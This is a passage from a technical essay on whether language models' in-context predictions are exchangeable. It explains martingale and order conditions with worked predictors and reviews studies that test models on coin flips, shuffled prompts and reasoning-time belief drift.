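Even with two symbols, the martingale condition can't replace the order condition. Consider a predictor that starts at 0.5 and sets each new prediction to 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest item. If the current prediction is $p$, the next one will be $0.8p + 0.2$ with probability $p$, and $0.8p$ with probability $1-p$. The average is

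$$0.8p + 0.2p = p$$

so the martingale condition holds exactly, and with it the swap condition. But the history 10 takes the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.48, while 01 takes it to 0.4 and then to 0.52. The sequences 110 and 101 both have probability 0.096, and 011 has probability 0.104.

Forecasters call this exponential smoothing. The latest item has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, suggest it for a forecaster who has only vague opinions about how the data depend on each other but feels that older observations should count for less. A martingale test can completely miss extra weight on recent items, even though this is an obvious thing to look for in a language model.

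Some urns behave the same way. One such urn starts with one white and one black ball, as in the Pólya urn, but gains one ball of the drawn colour after the first draw and three after the second. Two of its six balls are then white if the draws were white then black, but four are white if they were black then white. Berti and colleagues (2004) show that an urn like this satisfies the martingale condition for any fixed schedule of additions, but is exchangeable only if the number of added balls never changes.

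### What the martingale condition guarantees in the long run

Predictions that stay between 0 and 1 and satisfy the martingale condition converge with probability one, and the proportion of 1s in the sequence converges to the same limit. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo proved that the sequence is then asymptotically exchangeable, which means that as we discard more and more of its beginning, the joint probabilities of what remains approach those of some exchangeable sequence.

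We can work out the limiting exchangeable sequence for the smoothing rule. Each item moves the prediction by 0.2 times the difference between the item and the prediction, so the prediction can only settle if that difference shrinks to zero. It must therefore end up near 0 with only 0s arriving, or near 1 with only 1s arriving. From a start at 0.5, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the limiting sequence is either all 0s or all 1s, each with probability 0.5. The prior for that sequence doesn't match the rule's early predictions. Under the prior, a single 1 would make the next item certain to be 1, whereas the smoothing rule gives that a probability of 0.6.

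The smoothing rule does not produce a stationary sequence, which is one where the joint probabilities for a block of consecutive items don't depend on where the block starts. Under smoothing, every position has probability 1/2 of holding a 1. But the probability that two neighbours are both 1 is 0.30 at the start, 0.37 after ten items and 0.47 after fifty, and it approaches 0.5. Fortini and Petrone describe a c.i.d. sequence that is not exchangeable as one where the researcher assumes the process evolves over time in a restricted way.

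Kallenberg proved that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is both c.i.d. and stationary. The result on asymptotic exchangeability gives a short proof of the harder direction, that a c.i.d. and stationary sequence is exchangeable. If the sequence is c.i.d., blocks far along it are nearly exchangeable, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit. If it is also stationary, a block at the start has the same distribution as a block of the same length however far along, so it must be exactly exchangeable.

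Stationarity is not enough without the martingale condition. The predictor that always gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol is stationary if its first symbol is a fair toss. It fails the martingale condition because, after a 1, it gives probability 2/3 to a 1 in the next position but 5/9 to a 1 in the position after that.

| Predictor of 0s and 1s | Order | Swap and martingale | Stationary | Exchangeable |
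|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Laplace's rule averaged with 1/2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Smoothing (0.8 and 0.2) | no | yes | no | no |
| 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol | no | no | yes | no |

A predictor can also violate the martingale condition slightly and still be asymptotically exchangeable. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*, measure the violation after each history by the largest difference, over all events, between the probabilities for the next item and for the one after it. If these differences have a finite sum, the sequence is asymptotically exchangeable. One of their examples is a series of measurements of a single unknown quantity, with a noise level that changes over time but steadily approaches a limit.

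A language model can't be expected to satisfy any such condition exactly. I think this helps less with that problem than it seems to, because no finite number of measured gaps can show whether an infinite sum is finite. Gaps that stay at 0.001 forever have an infinite sum, even though gaps that start at 0.1 and halve at every step add up to only 0.2.

Dreassi and colleagues warn against concluding much from asymptotic exchangeability. They construct a sequence that has this property even though its running average never converges. Predictions that average Laplace's rule with 1/2 also produce an asymptotically exchangeable sequence. The proportion of 1s drifts back towards 1/2, so in the limit the sequence behaves like flips of a fair coin. A model that predicted this way would gradually lose what it had learned from the prompt but would still be asymptotically exchangeable.

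### What counts as one item

A tester first has to decide what counts as an item. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) expect exchangeability only for whole items, such as question–answer pairs, not for individual tokens. An item includes any separator that marks its end.

A model may also give some probability to text that isn't a legal item, such as a comment in the middle of a list of coin tosses. The tester can rescale the probabilities of the legal items so that they sum to one, but is then testing an adjusted predictor. Similarly, if the tester supplies the questions and looks only at the answers, the test leaves out the model's probabilities for the questions, which are part of the joint probability of the sequence.

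### Shuffling the history

To test the order condition, a tester shuffles the items in a prompt, which keeps their counts fixed, and compares the predictions for the next item. If the model's interface returns probabilities, each order takes one query and there is no sampling noise. The probabilities may still vary when the same prompt is repeated, and the tester can measure this variation by repeating it. If the interface returns only generated text, the tester has to estimate each probability from repeated samples. With 1,000 samples and a probability near 1/2, the standard error is about 0.016.

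The choice of orders affects how easily the test can detect order dependence. Under the smoothing rule, a history of ten items with five 1s gives a prediction of 0.73 if all the 1s come last and 0.27 if they all come first. Random shuffles typically give predictions only about 0.09 away from 0.5, so a handful of them would provide weaker evidence than the two sorted orders.

No amount of shuffling can expose Laplace's rule averaged with 1/2, since its predictions are identical for every order of the history.

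### Comparing the two orders of the next pair

Testing the swap condition requires querying the model on three prompts: the history alone, the history followed by $a$, and the history followed by $b$. These queries give all four probabilities in the equation. The test again works best with access to the model's probabilities, and it requires no generated text.

Comparing the probabilities of 10 and 01 as the next two symbols detects the averaged rule only if the tester picks suitable histories. At the start, the two pairs are equally probable because the rule treats the two symbols alike. After a single 1, their probabilities differ by 0.0104, but after 35 ones in 50 symbols they differ by only 0.0009. A tester with exact probabilities could still detect that difference, but one with access only to samples would need about 2.3 million sampled pairs for the difference to reach twice its standard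 error.

The smoothing rule passes this test after every history, so a tester who wants to detect both kinds of failure also has to run the shuffling test.

### Comparing predictions with rollouts

A rollout is a continuation sampled from the model one item at a time, with each sample fed back as input. To test the martingale condition, a tester generates many rollouts from the same prompt and compares the average prediction at some later position with the model's immediate prediction. For items with two possible values, looking one extra step ahead requires no sampling, because the tester can average over both values. Looking $k$ extra steps ahead this way would require $2^k$ continuations, so longer comparisons use random rollouts. Ye and colleagues estimate the one-extra-step comparison from samples and use it as a penalty during training.

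Longer rollouts can make a small violation easier to detect. For the averaged rule after 35 ones in 50 items, the immediate prediction is 0.596, but the average prediction falls to 0.569 after 50 generated items. This gap of 0.027 is about thirty times the gap after one extra step. If the tester counts how many of 1,000 rollouts have a 1 at the final position, the standard error is about 0.016, which is still too large to detect the gap reliably. Averaging the model's probabilities at that position, rather than the sampled items, brings the standard error below 0.001.

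Long rollouts can also go wrong just because the model leaves the task. Falck and colleagues point out that even a small probability of leaving at each step makes this likely eventually. At 1% per step, 63% of rollouts would have left the task within 100 steps. They therefore keep their rollouts fairly short and design their checks to be robust to such lapses, for example by removing outliers. However, shorter rollouts give a slow drift less time to build up, and some of the removed outliers could be real violations.

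Their first check compares averages at different positions, so it can miss failures that cancel out. In rollouts from the predictor that favours repeats, started from an empty prompt, each item is 1 with probability 1/2. The average is therefore the same at every position, although the martingale condition fails after every non-empty history. Their second check would catch this failure because it compares an item's relationship to its near and distant successors. For this predictor, two neighbouring items are both 1 with probability 1/3, and two items with one between them are both 1 with probability 5/18. Under the martingale condition, these two probabilities would be equal.

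To decide how much variation to allow, Falck and colleagues run the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model and compute the range in which its results usually fall. They have to choose a prior for this model. They report that two quite different beta priors gave almost the same range in one of their coin experiments with 50 observed tosses, so the choice matters little once there is a moderate amount of data.

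The smoothing rule satisfies both checks exactly, since both follow from the martingale condition. A rollout test can't check every consequence of the condition, and Falck and colleagues check only the two they consider most important in practice.

### Why passing a finite set of checks proves little

A single clear violation refutes exchangeability, because the conditions have to hold after every history. No finite set of checks can establish it. For example, a predictor could follow Laplace's rule for its first 1,000 items and afterwards always give probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol. It would pass every check limited to those first items.

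Even for short prompts, a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. Berti and colleagues call the exact conditions for exchangeability "quite hard to check in real problems", even for predictive rules written as formulas. For a language model, a tester can report the largest violation among the histories tried and the size of violation that the test would probably have detected.

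## Do language models pass the martingale test?

In the first direct test, language models mostly passed on short rollouts of coin flips and failed more often on long ones. Falck and colleagues presented the test at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, using models released between 2020 and 2023 that have all since been superseded. They concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the coin test on current models, though several have applied the martingale condition to other tasks.

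### Invented patients in a clinical trial

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to explain why the condition matters. A company compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 in each group, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, it has 50 results and wants to know whether to continue. It gives those results to a language model, which simulates the other 50 patients one at a time. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if the new drug does well enough on average.

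Suppose the model's forecast for the last patient becomes more favourable, on average, after it generates the patients in between as a rollout. This is the "introspective hallucination" described earlier, since nobody treated those patients. The forecast for a given patient then also depends on whether the model generates that patient 51st or 100th, although the trial's design makes position irrelevant.

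The company might also ask how much it would learn by treating the remaining patients. If the martingale condition holds, the proportion of recoveries in each rollout converges as the rollout gets longer, and the spread of these limits across rollouts measures the model's uncertainty about the drug's true success rate. Data from more real patients should reduce that spread. If the condition fails, the spread no longer measures this uncertainty.

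### The three statistics

The test starts from $n$ observed items and collects $J$ rollouts of $m$ items each. The first statistic, $T_1$, measures drift in the mean. Writing $z_i^{(j)}$ for item $i$ of rollout $j$, it is

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(z_i^{(j)} - z_{i+m/2}^{(j)}\right)$$

which is the average of the first half of the rollouts minus the average of the second half. Under the martingale condition its expected value is zero. A negative value for coin flips means that 1s become more common as the rollout goes on.

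The statistic $T_2$ concerns the correlation between successive samples. It multiplies each item by the difference between the next item and a later one, and averages the products. For coin flips, this compares how often two neighbours are both 1 with how often two items further apart are both 1. Its expected value is also zero under the martingale condition.

$T_3$ measures the spread of estimates over rollouts. For a coin, each rollout's estimate is its proportion of 1s, and $T_3$ is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these proportions. It tests whether uncertainty shrinks at the right speed as the model sees more data. Under Laplace's rule, with a balanced history and rollouts half as long as the history, $T_3$ falls from about 0.16 after 50 observed flips to about 0.08 after 200.

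### Results on coins, numbers and symptoms

In the main coin experiment, Falck and colleagues showed each model 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They told the model in the prompt that the flips were independent and identically distributed, with an unknown probability of a 1. They generated 200 rollouts of 25 flips and 200 of 100 flips, shuffling the observed flips before each rollout so that the result would not depend on one unusual order. To find the range in which $T_1$ and $T_2$ should fall, they ran the same procedure 300 times with Laplace's rule in place of the language model.

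The models were Meta's Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On rollouts of 25 flips, most models stayed within the range. GPT-4 was the main exception, with violations at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent on rollouts of 100 flips. Histories of 20 and 100 flips gave similar results, and replacing the digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference.

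They also had the two 7B models generate 1,000 flips after observing 100. $T_1$ was consistently large and negative, so the models generated more and more 1s. A small, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did badly even on short rollouts. They took this as a sign that the task requires some ability to learn in context.

In the second experiment, the items were numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. When the mean was −1 and the models saw 100 numbers and then generated 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition. The results were similar with a mean of 1, but the models often passed with a mean of 0. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean must generate numbers with a variance of at least 1.

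The third experiment used short patient records in ordinary words, listing whether each patient had a fever and whether they had an invented disease. The true chance of disease was 30% without a fever and 70% with one. The paper's main text gives 80 observed patients and 40 generated ones, while its appendix gives 100 and 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the expected range.

Falck and colleagues used a fair coin and short rollouts for $T_3$, the one setting where all the models they compared roughly satisfied the martingale condition. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as the number of flips grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian pattern without matching it exactly.

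### Could the reference model be at fault?

The expected ranges come from a particular Bayesian model, so a language model's results might fall outside them just because it has a different prior. Falck and colleagues respond by citing the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate. The curve is centred on the value that best fits the data, and its width does not depend on the prior. The theorem requires the prior to give some probability to the region around the true value, and the assumed form of the data to be correct. They argue that, with a moderate number of observations, a result clearly outside the ranges therefore rules out nearly all "reasonable" Bayesian models, whatever their priors.

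For $T_1$ on coin flips, we can bound the standard deviation without the theorem. Under any prior over coins, the flips in a rollout are independent given the bias $\theta$. The difference between the means of its two halves therefore has mean zero and variance $4\theta(1-\theta)/m$, which is at most $1/m$. Averaging over $J$ rollouts reduces this bound to $1/(Jm)$. With 200 rollouts of 100 flips, the standard deviation of $T_1$ is at most 0.0071 for every prior, so a drift of 0.03 would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

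The objection is stronger for the experiment with numbers, because the expected range there depends on the variance of the predictor's distribution. An exchangeable predictor with a variance much larger than 1 would produce larger values of $T_1$ by chance, and some of them would fall outside a range calculated for a variance of 1. Such a predictor would be inconsistent with the prompt, which states the variance, but it could still fit a prior over i.i.d. sources. Similarly, GPT-3.5's variance of 0.71 fits the stated task badly but is not in itself a sign of incoherence.

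$T_3$ depends most on the reference model, because even its expected value varies with the prior when there are few observations. Falck and colleagues argue that no single prior would account for GPT-3.5's results. The model's narrow spread after a few flips would require a strong prior close to the true bias, but such a prior would also keep the spread narrow later, when GPT-3.5's was too wide.

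Their argument about Llama 2 is less convincing. They suggest that its results after many flips would require something like a Beta(100, 100) prior, and that this would make the spread much larger after a few flips. But that prior is concentrated near 1/2, so it would make the early spread smaller.

### Why long rollouts fail more often

The test is more sensitive on longer rollouts, because $T_1$ varies less by chance and a slow drift has more time to build up. For a roughly fair coin and 200 rollouts, 95% of the values of $T_1$ under Laplace's rule lie within about 0.03 of zero when each rollout has 25 flips, and within about 0.014 when each has 100.

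After 35 ones in 50 flips, the rule that averages Laplace's rule with 1/2 has an expected $T_1$ of about 0.008 on the short rollouts and 0.018 on the long ones. It would nearly always pass the short test and would fail the long one about three times in four. The good results on short coin rollouts therefore don't rule out a steady drift of this size.

Long rollouts also give a model more chances to lapse. At the 1% lapse rate used as an example earlier, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Removing rollouts with unusual averages, as Falck and colleagues do, is more likely to catch a lapse near the start of a rollout than one near the end, because a late lapse changes only a few items. $T_1$ alone can't distinguish a model that reasons like a Bayesian until it lapses from one that drifts a little at every step. Plotting the average prediction separately for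 rollouts that stay on task would help.

A tester also needs to know roughly how large a violation must be to matter. Falck and colleagues derive a threshold from the use of rollouts to measure uncertainty. The posterior variance of a coin's bias is of order $1/n$, so the error in $T_2$ must be smaller than that for the estimated variance to be informative. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the variance is only about 0.005.

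### The effect of instruction tuning

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed worst. They were also the only models tested that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow requests and give answers people prefer. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may have made the models less Bayesian. The largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which is otherwise similar, and this supports their suggestion.

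The evidence from GPT-4 is harder to interpret because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in size and training and was also tested differently. OpenAI offered it only through a chat interface that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. To prevent GPT-4 from recognising its own output, the researchers requested one flip at a time and added each flip to the user's part of the prompt.

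Xie and colleagues proposed that Bayesian behaviour comes from the initial training on text. Instruction tuning could have distorted the probabilities later, so a failure caused by it would be little evidence against their hypothesis. But instruction tuning can't explain all the failures, because Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 also violated the condition on numbers, and Llama 2 and Mistral violated it on very long coin rollouts. When Falck and colleagues trained the small GPT-3 further on 10,000 sequences of coin flips with random biases, it satisfied the condition better but still failed some checks.

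### Asking the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Drift to Coherence* that coin flips and random numbers are far from what people use language models for. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked the model to answer one question 100 times, drawing each answer at random from its own probabilities for the options. The model could see its earlier answers. Because each question had only a few options, the researchers could read the exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples.

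For Llama 3.1 8B on a common-sense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off, which violates the martingale condition. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, drawn independently from the model beforehand. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its immediate prediction matched its predictions for later answers. On 50 questions from three benchmarks, each method reduced the gap between immediate and later predictions, and combining them reduced it most.

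They compare the early drift to the warm-up period of a simulation and suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it cannot express at once. Their accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B make this hard to accept for rollouts without seeds:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Rollouts, no seeds | Rollouts, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
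| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

If the probabilities in the unseeded rollouts converge to the model's true belief, that belief is much less accurate than the answer the model gives when asked once. A simpler explanation is that asking for a long list of random answers changes the task, and the seeds show the model what the list should look like.

A level average is also weak evidence of coherence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The predictor that favours repeats produces a level average too when it starts from an empty prompt. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would produce independent draws from fixed probabilities, so it would satisfy the martingale condition exactly without learning anything from its context. This experiment therefore doesn't replace a test in which the model has examples to learn from.

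### Belief change during reasoning

Other researchers have applied a martingale condition to a model's confidence in a claim while it reasons. A Bayesian can't expect to become more confident in a claim, because her current probability already accounts for the evidence she expects to see. This holds for every prior, including those under which the order of the evidence matters, so these tests do not test for exchangeability.

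He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting view predicts the direction in which its view will move. A second model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed in the claim from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the confidence before a step, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. With a score of 0.1, claims that start at 0.8 rise by 0.06 relative to claims that start at 0.2. He and colleagues call a positive score "belief entrenchment".

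They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and peer reviews of machine-learning papers. When a model reasoned step by step on its own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for the forum. But when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

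Random errors in the judge's ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If the starting confidence is rated too high by chance, the next change tends to look like a fall, which pushes the score below zero. A systematic error could explain the positive scores, because people often hedge at the start of an argument and write more firmly at the end, and a judge may read the firmer wording as greater confidence. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but human readers could make the same mistake.

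*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same score to AI agents that run experiments to find good candidates, using an earlier belief to correct for noise in the measured one. It adds a second test, which checks whether the agent's beliefs move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls, as a Bayesian's should. These agents receive new results between one belief and the next, so the martingale condition is easier to interpret for them than for a model that reasons without new data.

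Reasoning without new evidence is a problem for the test because an ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from it. She has already worked out everything that follows from her information. A real reasoner has not, and *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows why its answers may then drift for good reasons. The paper distinguishes the probability that the current answer is correct from the probability that the final answer will be correct. An exact forecast of the final answer's correctness is always a martingale, however good or bad the reasoning is, but the probability that the current answer is correct can rise or fall predictably.

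In one experiment, researchers inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning of a small model at 90 points where it had already found the right one. The model was correct only 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time if it could go on reasoning, almost the same as without the interruption. Anyone who knew this could predict at the moment of the interruption that accuracy would improve greatly, so the immediate answers violate a martingale condition, even though the continued reasoning is useful.

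Some of the drift that He and colleagues measured could also be useful. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.6 in claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time. Its confidence should rise as it reasons, which would give a positive score. But in forecasting, the combinations with scores further from zero were also less accurate, which is evidence against this interpretation. He and colleagues did not find this link for peer review. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the drift in open-ended questions is useful.

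### Coin experiments on newer models

Two studies from 2026 also test models on coin flips, but without rollouts. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 flips to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and compared each model's probability of heads after every flip with Laplace's rule. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 1/2, while the larger models' probabilities often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

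This shows that the models don't have a uniform prior, but it can't show that they have no prior. A Bayesian might believe that every coin lands heads either 5% or 95% of the time. After 75 heads in 100 flips, she would put the probability of heads on the next flip at almost exactly 0.95, far above Laplace's 0.745. Her predictions are still exchangeable, so she would pass a martingale test.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models hold their predictions. They gave nine open-weight models (8 to 397 billion parameters) a record of earlier coin flips, then added new flips and compared how much the old and new flips affected each model's estimate. For a Bayesian with any beta prior, 64 old flips count exactly as much as 64 new ones. For the models, 64 old flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed the old flips individually,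 and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only their totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

When a reasoning step first added the totals to the context, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both formats. Li and colleagues did not test the martingale condition, and a predictor can satisfy it while giving old observations too little weight, as the smoothing rule described earlier shows. But an exchangeable predictor cannot give a flip less weight merely because it came earlier.

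## Do predictions change when the same observations are reordered?

The predictions of general-purpose language models usually change when the same observations are reordered. Rearranging 20 coin flips can change a model's predicted probability for the next flip by about 0.1, and rearranging a list of 2,000 items can turn a correct answer about the list into a wrong one. Reordering a prompt directly tests whether predictions depend on order, so it can detect extra weight on recent items, which a martingale test can miss.

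### Recency, primacy and pattern-seeking

Order effects include recency, where later items influence the prediction more than earlier ones, and primacy, where earlier items have more influence. Another is pattern-seeking, where the prediction depends on patterns in the sequence, such as streaks or strict alternation.

These predictors give different probabilities after the history 10101010. It contains as many 1s as 0s, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.5 that the next item is a 1. The smoothing rule described earlier gives 0.45, because the latest item is a 0. A predictor that gives extra weight to early items would give slightly more than 0.5, because the first item is a 1. One that continues the alternating pattern would give a probability close to 1.

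A Bayesian can reasonably expect an alternating sequence of coin flips to keep alternating. Suppose she initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a source that always produces a particular alternating sequence, and the rest to a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. The coin would produce the first 20 flips of that sequence with a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, so after seeing them, her odds in favour of the alternating source are about 3,900 to 1. Her predictions depend on order because her prior includes a source with memory, so she fails the order condition even though she updates by Bayes' rule.

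### Shuffled coin flips

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on coin flips in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. In a February 2026 version of the paper, they tested a deployed model that they identify as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They shuffled the flips in the prompt, keeping the number of 1s fixed, and recorded the model's probability for the next flip. Across orders, this probability had a variance of 0.0102 after 20 flips and 0.0024 after 200. An exchangeable predictor would have a variance of zero at both lengths.

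The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.05. For comparison, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen equal numbers of 1s and 0s has a posterior standard deviation for the coin's bias of about 0.10 after 20 flips and 0.035 after 200. So rearranging the flips moved GPT-4o mini's prediction by at least as much as this Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about the coin. The two quantities measure different things, since the Bayesian's prediction doesn't change when the flips are rearranged, but the comparison shows that the effect of order is not negligible.

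The comparison assumes that half the flips were 1s, but Chlon and colleagues do not state how many 1s these prompts contained. If only a fifth of the flips were 1s, the Bayesian's standard deviations would be about 0.09 and 0.03, and the order effect would be slightly larger relative to them.

It is also useful to compare the model with predictors whose order effects we can calculate. One is a Bayesian who thinks that each flip may depend on the one before it. She has two unknown biases, one for flips that follow a 1 and one for flips that follow a 0, with a uniform prior on each. After a 0, she applies Laplace's rule to just those flips that followed earlier 0s. The calculated figures below are for random shuffles of balanced flips:

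| Predictor | Variance across orders, 20 flips | Variance across orders, 200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian who allows one flip of memory | 0.0108 | 0.0012 |
| Smoothing (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.0164 | 0.0267 |
| GPT-4o mini (measured, balance unknown) | 0.0102 | 0.0024 |

After 20 flips, GPT-4o mini's predictions vary about as much as those of an exact Bayesian with this wider prior. The variance therefore counts against a prior over i.i.d. sources, but it can't rule out a prior over sources with memory. After 200 flips, the variance of GPT-4o mini's predictions is about twice that Bayesian's, so this particular prior fits well after 20 flips but not after 200.

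The smoothing rule's variance rises with length because the rule keeps relying on the last few flips, however long the sequence is. GPT-4o mini's variance fell to about a quarter, which suggests that the model uses more of the history as it grows. The variances don't show which way the predictions moved, because recency, primacy and pattern-seeking can all produce the same variance. Telling them apart would require comparing the predictions for particular orders.

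Chlon and colleagues also shuffled sequences of three symbols and the worked examples that precede the question in few-shot prompts. Two of the variances were 0.0178 and 0.0370, or standard deviations of about 0.13 and 0.19. A shift of 0.19 is enough to change the model's preferred answer when two answers are fairly close.

Another version of the paper reports a shuffling test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Chlon and colleagues took 64 sets of 16 observations and compared the model's predictions under 16 different orders of each set. The variance was 0.0051, a standard deviation of about 0.07.

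They also measured a proxy, the "gap" between the model's successive predictions. This does not test whether order matters, because the flips are not rearranged. Any predictor that learns must change its prediction when a new flip arrives. Under Laplace's rule, the next flip moves the prediction by about 0.022 after 20 balanced flips and by about 0.0025 after 200, so the gap shrinks as the sequence grows even for a perfectly exchangeable predictor.

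A shuffling test needs to keep the layout of the prompt fixed, because layout can also change predictions. In their coin experiment, Samanta and colleagues gave models the same flips in the same order, either all in one message or one at a time over a conversation. The two formats produced visibly different predictions in the smaller models, and the difference shrank as the models got larger.

### How much do older flips count?

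In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that recent observations affect predictions more than earlier ones, although their main conclusion favours the Bayesian view. They tested small open-weight models from several families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from the models' outputs.

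The first experiment used 50 different wordings to request a coin flip, with no earlier flips in the prompt. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Including actual flips had more influence. Three flips moved the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 did not make them match it. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference.

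Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of the error comes from poor starting priors. A poor prior doesn't violate exchangeability, because any prior over a coin's bias gives exchangeable predictions.

A later experiment in their paper is more of a problem. To see how the models update, they generated sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating with a beta prior did not track the models' predictions well, so they added a discount $\gamma$ on older flips. The rule keeps a running count $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails. At each flip, it multiplies both counts by $\gamma$ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This is ordinary Bayesian updating when $\gamma = 1$, but with any smaller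 value, older flips count for less than newer ones.

The best-fitting discount was below 1 for all eight models that they list. In a long sequence, the latest flip has a share of $1-\gamma$ in the prediction, which gives the last column here:

| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Share of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
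| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |

For half of these models, the fitted rule gives the latest flip more weight than all the earlier flips together, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. They also say that instruction-tuned models generally have much lower values, which is true for Llama and Gemma, but for Mistral the instruction-tuned model has the higher value.

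In a long sequence, the discounted rule amounts to the smoothing rule with a weight of $1-\gamma$ on the latest flip. Like that rule, it breaks exchangeability but satisfies the martingale condition exactly. A model that followed it would pass the tests of Falck and colleagues on average for any value of $\gamma$, even if its predictions depended almost entirely on the last flip. A model can therefore do well on short coin rollouts while giving recent flips much more weight than earlier ones.

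The changing coin makes the fitted values hard to generalise. After 50 mostly heads flips and 50 mostly tails flips, Laplace's rule predicts about 0.5. A Bayesian who thinks that a coin can change would correctly predict mostly tails. The fit still counts against exchangeability, because the order condition has to hold after every history, including one that looks like a change of coin. But it doesn't show that the models discount old flips this heavily when the coin stays the same.

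A fixed discount seems too simple for GPT-4o mini. With a uniform prior and balanced flips, a discount of about 0.85 gives the variance that Chlon and colleagues measured after 20 flips. After 200 flips, the same discount would give a variance of about 0.02, roughly eight times what they measured.

Li and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, also suggests a recency effect, because when the prompt listed old flips individually, they counted for less than new ones. Their models were newer and much larger than Gupta and colleagues' models, so recency effects on coin flips aren't limited to small models.

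### Few-shot examples and long lists

Researchers knew about order effects before anyone used them to test exchangeability. According to Gupta and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the position of information in a few-shot prompt affects a model's performance, and proposed a method based on reordering the examples to reduce the problem. In 2023, Liu and colleagues described an effect called "lost in the middle", in which models give too little weight to information in the middle of a long prompt.

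These findings show that some orders lead to better performance than others. But an exchangeable predictor must give the same probabilities for every order, even when every order leads to the correct answer.

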